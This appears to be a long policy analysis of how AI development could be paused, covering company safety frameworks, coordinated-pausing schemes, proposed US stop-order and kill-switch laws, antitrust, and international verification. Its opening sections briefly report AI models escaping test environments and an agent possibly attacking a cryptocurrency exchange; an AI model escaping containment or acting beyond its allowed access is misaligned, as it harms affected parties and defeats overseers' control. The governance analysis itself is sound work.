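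OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in April 2025, requires strong safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met this requirement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

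Within days of OpenAI disclosing the July breach, critics argued that the company had already reached the point at which its own policy required it to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the policy as promising to "halt further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought one of the models involved seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. But he noted that it refers to security flaws "of all severity levels", so OpenAI could argue that the breach was not sufficient proof. OpenAI did not say whether the definition had been met and promised a technical report after its review.

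Johnson's group had disputed another part of the policy with OpenAI in February. OpenAI argued that certain safeguards were unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown it could work independently for long periods. Johnson said in July that this excuse no longer applied, since the new models had operated alone for days.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the first model the company had placed at the Critical level, which means that the models behind the breach never officially reached it. OpenAI had still paused training after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and imposed its strictest security rules. However, OpenAI let some training continue and had launched the model by 11 September.

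Under the wording that Nolan quotes, a halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it can end when the company finishes a document, as the US pause on virus research did. The policy separately requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy, much of which dates from 2023. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be stricter than the old rule, because a run would need a written justification even if no test had found a problem. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it required one safety review before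 a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause if it discovered certain capabilities. By June, the company said it expected to slow down if other developers did the same and outsiders could verify it. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. It still postponed pretraining for its next models in November.

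OpenAI paused without officially reaching its own threshold, and Anthropic slowed down after weakening its promise. Written commitments have been a poor guide to what either company would do. They have still helped critics, who could at least ask OpenAI whether it was following its own rules.

### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI set out a joint scheme in five steps:

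1. **Evaluation.** Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Individual pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. **Coordinated pause.** Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
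4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Restart.** Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to count as a failure, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. A broad definition of similarity could stop most of the industry over one company's mistake, while a narrow one could let a rival continue with almost the same model. They also advise developers to plan other uses for the computers that a pause would leave idle and to avoid promising release dates, both of which would reduce a developer's losses from a pause.

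The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in what makes a company comply.

| Version | Why a company would pause | Nearest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | OpenAI's two pauses |
| Agreement between developers | It has promised the others | Altman's suggestion of a joint pause |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, without power to start a pause |
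| Legal duty | The law requires it | Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous training |

In August, the industry got as far as the second step when OpenAI publicly announced its findings about Astra, which is one of the ways Alaga and Schuett suggest notifying other developers. Anthropic saw no need to pause, although it and Meta had both reported that their models had escaped from test environments. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, but nobody had agreed beforehand on a test that would settle the question, so each company applied its own.

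Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be difficult. Even willing companies would have to consider competition law. Alaga and Schuett think passing warnings through a third party could partly avoid that problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

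OpenAI brought in outsiders after the July breach. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the review, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated how the models had behaved and published their own reports. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, by contrast, are supposed to be in place before an incident happens.

The September incident suggests why that would help. The AI evaluator Transluce said that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and Kahn could not get OpenAI to comment. Researchers who work only from traces on the public internet can rarely confirm or rule out such a suspicion, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could check it quickly. It could also confirm that a paused run had stopped, that nobody had moved it to other computers, and that the company had met its conditions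 for restarting.

Alaga and Schuett list some of the powers this would require, including the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. They also suggest a channel for staff to report a company that skips its evaluations. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey found little support for having AI companies examine one another, so independent evaluators are the more likely choice.

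Evaluators who can only report what they find still depend on the company to act. Under the shared-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a single failed evaluation would oblige every participating developer to pause. That would solve the problem seen in August, when one company stopped and another saw no reason to. But a mistaken evaluation would stop several companies' work at once, and an auditor that relied on them for its income would hesitate to start such an expensive pause. Requiring a second auditor to confirm the result would make mistaken pauses less likely, and paying both auditors from a common fund would reduce the financial pressure on them.

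### While rivals continue

A leading company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead, and a company that is behind can't delay it at all. If the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months, the frontier stands still for about two months, until the rival catches up, and then advances at the rival's speed. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether and covered only part of its work, so they probably did little to delay the frontier.

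A company can do more about the danger from its own models. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 3% a month, and it would fall to about 2% if one of them stopped. The benefit would be greater if the most careless company stopped.

OpenAI paused both times because of this kind of danger. Its models had escaped their test environments, which engineers could repair in days or weeks. Other problems could take far longer to fix. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A company that stopped until it had solved that problem might wait for years while its competitors sold better models. OpenAI would struggle to wait that long, because it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

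Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should give a developer enough time to meet a safety standard rather than impose a fixed delay. Her approach makes more sense for safety, but it is harder for a company to follow alone, because its managers could not tell investors or customers when work would resume. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks humans will need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge, and wants governments to step in.

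OpenAI does not present its pauses as a substitute for coordination. When it announced the first one, Jakub Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools for this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by developers, combined with government measures to change their incentives and make monitoring easier. The company promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon".

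## Giving a government the power to order a pause

A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, but a government could take that choice away. The US government came close to doing so in June 2026, when it used a 2018 law on the export of sensitive technology to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models shortly after their release.

### The June withdrawal

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access to them, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

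Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that month, according to The Next Web. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick warned in his letter of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. In late June the department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after they were withdrawn.

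Lutnick could act quickly because export law required little of him. A senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order at the time. Export law also exempts such decisions from most of the court review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

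The letter controlled who could use two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training another. Shutting out foreign employees for longer could have slowed the company's research, but a team of US citizens could have continued it.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days before the letter. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump shelved it in May after a last-minute push by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

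Testing before release does not limit training either, and a company could largely avoid both measures by keeping a dangerous model for its own research.

The two measures also gave companies contradictory signals, because the administration ruled out compulsory licences and then imposed one within two weeks. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide the release into restricted tiers, which Nolan describes as part of a policy with few rules and little transparency. These events support Leicht's prediction that alarmed politicians without a prepared tool will improvise one.

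### What Europe can do

The European Union has more explicit powers over models on its market. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. As passed, the Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from August 2026 and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

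The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a large training run before it ends, but cannot stop the run because the Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A recall would also do little about open-weight models.

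### Could Washington order a pause today?

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that the US government could make American companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". This is plausible in practical terms. The United States has only about five frontier developers, an order to stop training is simple to write, and Anthropic obeyed the June letter.

The legal basis is much less certain. Lifland and colleagues concede that Congress may need to approve some of their proposals, as well as any agency with the power to compel audits. They mention the Defense Production Act as one way to control the supply of compute. This Korean War law lets presidents direct industry for national defence, but no court has decided whether a president could use it to forbid AI training.

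In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who ordered an AI pause without a clear statute might likewise have a few weeks before a court overturned the order. That would be long enough to contain an escaped model, but far too short for the delays of a year or more that many supporters of pacing want.

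Preparation would therefore give a government both legal authority and better tools. Lifland and colleagues suggest choosing auditors in advance, settling what access they would have, and learning to measure the capabilities of unreleased models. They also suggest starting trials now, including one requiring companies to spend 5 to 20% of their compute on safety research. These preparations would let a government allow some work to continue during a slowdown, instead of having to rely on a complete stop.

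### Four forms a standing power could take

| Form | Speed | Legitimacy | Cost | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant law with a trigger | Immediate if automatic, slow if legislators must vote | High, because legislators agree the terms beforehand | Low until someone uses it | Hard to aim at one company, but companies can game the trigger |
| Agency that issues stop orders | Days | Depends on published reasons and review | A permanent expert staff | High if one official can act alone |
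| Independent board | Days or weeks | High if both parties choose members | Staff, plus slower decisions | Lower, unless a president can dismiss members |
| Industry agreement exempt from competition law | Fast only if companies agree | Low, because companies decide for everyone | Little public money, but customers may pay | High, because rivals can collude |

A dormant law works best if its trigger is easy to measure and stays relevant. Legislators would have to keep revising a threshold as technology changed, which they seldom do quickly. None of the main bills in Congress is a dormant law. The superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September would start with a pause on advanced development, lasting until a new federal body had rules and a review process in place (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).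 Like the pauses on virus research, this one would end only when officials finished their work.

#### Stop orders from an agency

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, comes closest to a pause option in American legislation. Its emergency power covers developing a model and using it inside the company as well as releasing it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

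1. The largest developers must hire an independent assessor that the government has licensed. If the assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
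3. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes.

The last step gives the developer a way to end the order, which many proposed pauses lack. But the power is too narrow for pacing the whole frontier, because a catastrophic risk means a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would see a lot but could "still only act on large events". The Hugging Face breach would probably have required a report but not justified an order.

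Each order also applies to a particular developer's model. To stop every company, the secretary would apparently need a separate finding for each one, including companies whose models were not yet dangerous. Rapid progress towards recursive self-improvement would not be enough by itself to justify an order.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. As training methods improve, a developer could use far less compute to train a model as capable as one at today's threshold, and the law would not cover the new model.

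The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan House bill from July, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers to order a company to shut down or slow a model, and would require the company to maintain the means to do so. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A well-funded developer that had not started selling its model would be exempt, even if it were doing the most dangerous research.

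Neither power would be much use without experts to advise on it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office in charge in one line of its definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release their models anyway, so an understaffed agency would have little control.

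#### An independent board

A board could be modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members with staggered terms, no more than three from one party. Such a board would find it harder than a single secretary to act on a grudge, and companies might trust it with more information. It would also be slower, and its independence would depend on whether members could keep their jobs after displeasing a president. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the nuclear commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

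These forms could work together. An agency could stop one dangerous model for a few weeks, a board could decide whether to extend the order, and only legislators could authorise a long pause across the industry.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly looks like the kind of agreement the act was meant to prevent, even if the motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting the public from unsafe work. The court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Industries do agree on technical safety standards, though, so a shared test for dangerous capabilities is probably much safer legally than an agreement to slow releases.

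In September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a secret deal, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even preliminary talks.

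AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase suggests that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down. Sacks is right about a company acting alone, as OpenAI's two pauses show, but his argument does not address agreements between rivals, which create the legal risk.

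Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law already allows such cooperation or agencies should issue clearer guidance. Guidance would help with talks about testing, but it would not fully protect a joint slowdown, because customers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute.

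Congress could protect AI companies from antitrust suits with a narrow exemption. In 1975, it gave oil companies a similar defence for carrying out the International Energy Agency's emergency plans, with federal officials monitoring their meetings. An AI exemption could cover only agreed safety tests and a temporary limit on training, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. Earlier in 2026, senators proposed adding a narrow AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

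A government order would largely remove the need for an exemption, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another. The exemption matters most when a government is unwilling to give the order.

### The politics at the end of 2026

Trump is unwilling to slow AI down. On 13 September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a slowdown, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

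A president's good judgement cannot replace legal authority, as the steel case shows, and the next president might judge differently. Three months earlier, Trump's own administration had also wanted a way to stop a model. He apparently objects to slowing the industry as a whole. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) connects this objection with his view of AI as a contest with China.

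Congress has introduced many AI bills but passed few. By mid-September, 11 had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A pause power would therefore become law only if many Republicans supported it or the president changed his mind. The FRONTIER Act is a more promising starting point than the Sanders and Casar ban because it was introduced with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors.

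Some of the companies a pause would affect also want the government to have more power. In June, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests. After the withdrawal, Anthropic still supported such a power but called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

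### How someone could abuse the power

A government could use a pause power to punish a company it disliked, and the June episode shows how hard that would be to detect. An unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said its dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A company's reliability is relevant to safety, but officials could use the same complaint to hide a grudge. The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards and the later restrictions on OpenAI suggest that officials had a genuine concern, but outsiders could not be sure without a published order and the evidence behind it.

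A government or company could also exploit the power to get ahead. A president might order private companies to pause while a government project continued. The FRONTIER Act would not clearly prevent this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A leading company that had just finished a new model might lobby for a pause to hold its rivals back.

Hackers or a rogue official might try to seize the controls. A false order to stop could halt useful work, and a false order to resume could be worse. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection because companies would keep the shutdown equipment and the government would send them an order. An intruder in a government network could not turn off every model at once, and companies would have a chance to check that an order was real. If officials held a remote switch instead, they could act faster, but anyone who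 stole access to it could control the whole industry.

Leaving the equipment with companies also lets them refuse to pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied a 90-day order could face up to $900 million in civil penalties for a single continuing violation. A company spending tens of billions on AI might accept that penalty to gain a decisive lead, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations may be the stronger deterrent.

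### Which safeguards would help

Requiring two parties to authorise an order would make it less likely that one is issued by mistake or out of a grudge. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. This might restrain a rash secretary, but it would offer little protection against a vindictive president, because consultation does not give either official a veto and all three work for the president.

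The second approval should therefore come from outside the administration. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI stop order could work the same way, taking effect immediately, with a board or court deciding within a week whether it should continue.

Expiry dates prevent an emergency order from becoming permanent through neglect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a one-year pause would require a provisional order and then four final orders, each with a written finding. That is a reasonable burden for stopping one model, but it would make the power unsuitable for the decades-long halt that Barnett and Scher favour. Expiry dates also mean work resumes by default if officials are distracted or deadlocked. This is probably the right default for a short emergency stop, because a single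 secretary can order one, but a longer pause that legislators had approved could safely have a later end date.

Court review is most useful for making officials explain themselves. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and then an appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Judges may be reluctant to overrule the government on a technical danger, but they can tell when it has no evidence or has ignored its own procedure. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls, as they did in June, if they said they were acting against foreign espionage.

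Rules that bind every company alike, such as a cap on research compute, are the best protection against favouritism. But a uniform rule is a poor response to one company's escaped model, because it restricts careful companies along with the careless one. It makes more sense to handle such cases with orders to individual companies, kept short and strictly reviewed, and to use uniform limits for any slowdown of the whole frontier.

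Even a uniform American rule would not apply to developers in China. After the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed well in July, Sacks cited it to argue that American approval rules would give Chinese developers an opening, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His objection is stronger against a long domestic pause than against a three-week order to repair one model, because three weeks would be only a small part of a lead of several months.

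## Making a pause hold between countries

Like a company, a country that pauses alone can gain no more time than its lead. The United States' lead over China may be only four to eight months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

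An international pause would still depend on domestic legal powers, because no government can credibly promise its rivals a pause it has no authority to order.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Axios called the race to build AI a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this framing may make the problem look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither races, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between the other two.

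If its rival is going to race, a country has reason to race too, because winning means both a lower risk of extinction and a better world if people survive. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and leading the world may not be worth that.

Whether it is worth it depends on how much you value each outcome, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose that survival is worth 100 points if your country leads, 50 if the rival leads and 75 if neither dominates, while extinction is worth nothing. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to win. These are the points your country can expect:

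| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You race | 50 | 35 |

If the rival sees its own position in the same way, this is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter wants to stay if the others will. Similarly, the situation is stable if both countries hold back, but also if both race.

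The game is a stag hunt only under certain conditions:

- **A world led by the rival must be much better than extinction.** If it were worth less than about 11 points, and the shared world remained halfway between the other two, you would race even against a rival that held back. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Racing alone must look very dangerous.** With the other figures unchanged, a government that put the risk of racing alone below 32.5% would race.
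- **Holding back must make AI much safer.** If restraint on both sides left a risk of more than a third, racing alone would be the better choice.

Both governments must also believe all this. Carlsmith warns that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary may race regardless and may not want an agreement. President Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which fits that description. Vice President JD Vance was less definite. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites this as an example of the assurance dilemma, the difficulty of knowing whether a rival will keep its word.

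The points give a rough idea of how confident a government would need to be that its rival will hold back. With no way to detect cheating, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above 46%. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the government to rejoin the race on equal terms, the required chance falls to about 15%, because wrongly trusting the rival would do much less harm. Verification therefore makes an agreement easier to reach as well as to enforce.

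Carlsmith adds that expectations can be self-fulfilling, because if each government announces that the other is bound to cheat, both will race. This is one reason Lifland wants the United States to pause before negotiating, to show China that it is serious. But pausing first would use up some of the American lead, and China might take advantage of the pause.

### What would have to be ready

An international pause would have to start with a count of chips, because any uncounted chip could be used for forbidden work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a worldwide registry, a record of each chip's owners from the factory onwards, and identity checks on buyers. Even a good count would miss some chips. If a country had five million advanced chips and the registry missed 2% of them, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, about as many as the largest AI data centres held in 2024.

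Governments would then declare where the chips are. A data centre with 100,000 chips of that generation draws about 150 megawatts, so other countries could compare the declarations with satellite images and electricity records. Smaller sites are easier to hide. An honest declaration would also be awkward for China, because some of its chips arrived in breach of US export controls. An amnesty for those chips would probably produce a more accurate count.

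Inspectors would check the declarations in person. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing them in laboratories and data centres, where they could examine equipment and company data and question employees. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is persuasive for sites the inspectors know about. To check other sites, they would need the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand such visits, but none of them used it in the 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997.

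Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The best methods use hardware controls, which Barnett and colleagues rated low for readiness. A cruder method is to limit each chip's fast connections to a small, fixed group of other chips. Such a group could still run AI agents that do research, but inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, so a company would have less reason to worry about exposing its secrets.

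Finally, governments would have to agree on how to penalize a country that cheats. The most credible penalty is to let everyone else resume development at once, because no country would need persuading to do so. This could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a world led by the rival is worth 0 points to you and a shared world is worth 50. You can then expect 45 points if both countries hold back and 50 if you cheat undetected, but only 25 if the rival finds out in time and both race. Any chance of detection above 20% would make cheating worse for you, on average, than holding back.

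The threat would not work on a government that sees little danger in a race. If it put the risk of extinction at 5% in every case, and otherwise used the values in the table, it would cheat unless it was certain to be caught. Deterring such a government would require a different threat, such as cutting off its supply of chips. Carlsmith also mentions that countries could build data centres that a rival could easily attack if cooperation broke down. Any penalty would have to take effect within the breakout time, before the cheating government had a dangerous model.

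Much of this could start before anyone agreed to a pause.

| Part | What a country or its allies could build now | What needs the rival's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Count of chips | A registry of the chips their own companies design, make or buy | A count of chips made in the rival country |
| Declared data centres | A list of their own sites, and estimates of the rival's from satellite images | The rival's own list |
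| Inspection | Trained inspectors and trial visits at home | Access to the rival's sites and staff |
| Checks on what chips do | Research, and trials in their own data centres | The same devices in the rival's data centres |
| Response to cheating | A decision about what they would do themselves | A shared standard of proof and a deadline |

The United States and its allies can do more of what is in the middle column than most countries can, because their companies design and make most advanced AI chips. The right-hand column is shorter but contains the hardest parts. Preparing alone would still save time later. It would also let American negotiators offer China inspection methods that US companies already accept, instead of asking China to accept them first.

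A registry built only to enforce export controls would give China good reason to conceal its chips from the country trying to limit them.

### Three designs

A treaty can give governments the option to pause, or signing it can itself be the decision to pause. The most complete draft is Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The researchers describe many of their numbers as guesses that need further study. They suggest that such details might be left out of the treaty, just as each country settles the details of its nuclear inspections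 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Adopting this agreement would be a decision to pause, because the ban would begin when the agreement took effect. But Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover the different parts. Governments could adopt the chip registry and inspections first and leave the ban for later. That would be very close to the Off Switch that the same institute proposed a few months earlier.

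The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* looks more like an option to pause. One of its eight authors works at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, but the paper sets out what a pause would require without assuming that the political will exists. Rules would set a limit on training, controls on chips and their sale would prevent most violations, and inspections would look for the rest. The paper compares this to taxation, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors check afterwards. An expert panel would revise the limit, lowering it when a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than before.

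Where governments set the limit determines whether the button makes a pause possible or starts one. A limit well above the largest training run so far would stop nothing on the first day, and governments could lower it in an emergency. The paper mentions 10^25 operations, a figure regulatory proposals often use. Frontier models passed that some time ago, so enforcing it as a ceiling would start a pause immediately. The button would also leave much of the research done by AI agents unrestricted, because it limits only training.

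AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of how events should go. In its "Plan A", the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. Plan A includes a decision to slow down and describes how the two governments would use an ability to do so that they don't yet have.

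| | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Compute Pause Button | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and dangerous research | Training runs above a compute limit | The pace of development towards superintelligence |
| When the limits start to bite | When the treaty takes effect | When a training run would exceed the limit | When the United States and China agree to act |
| How long they last | Until development can proceed safely | Temporarily, with no fixed period | About ten years |
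| Option or decision | A decision, but governments could adopt the verification first | An option if the limit is high, a decision if it is low | A decision |

The designs also differ in how well they would withstand cheating. A secret project with few chips might take the lead if everyone else has stopped, but under a slowdown such as Plan A, it would have to overtake permitted developers who are still advancing. A complete halt therefore needs stricter verification than a slowdown, although violations are easier to recognise when nobody may train at all.

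People who want the ability to pause without deciding to pause could take the registry and inspections from any of these designs. They would have to leave out the date when limits begin, and China would want to know who could set that date later.

### What China has said

TechRadar's news feature *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing accused American organisations of fearmongering in September and described their calls for a slowdown as coming from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had written in his September essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world.

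China's suspicion is reasonable. A pause that preserved everyone's position would preserve the American lead, which Amodei openly wanted to keep. China might accept a limit more readily if it could catch up part of the way, or if the United States relaxed some of its chip controls in exchange. It would be hard to win support in Washington for either concession.

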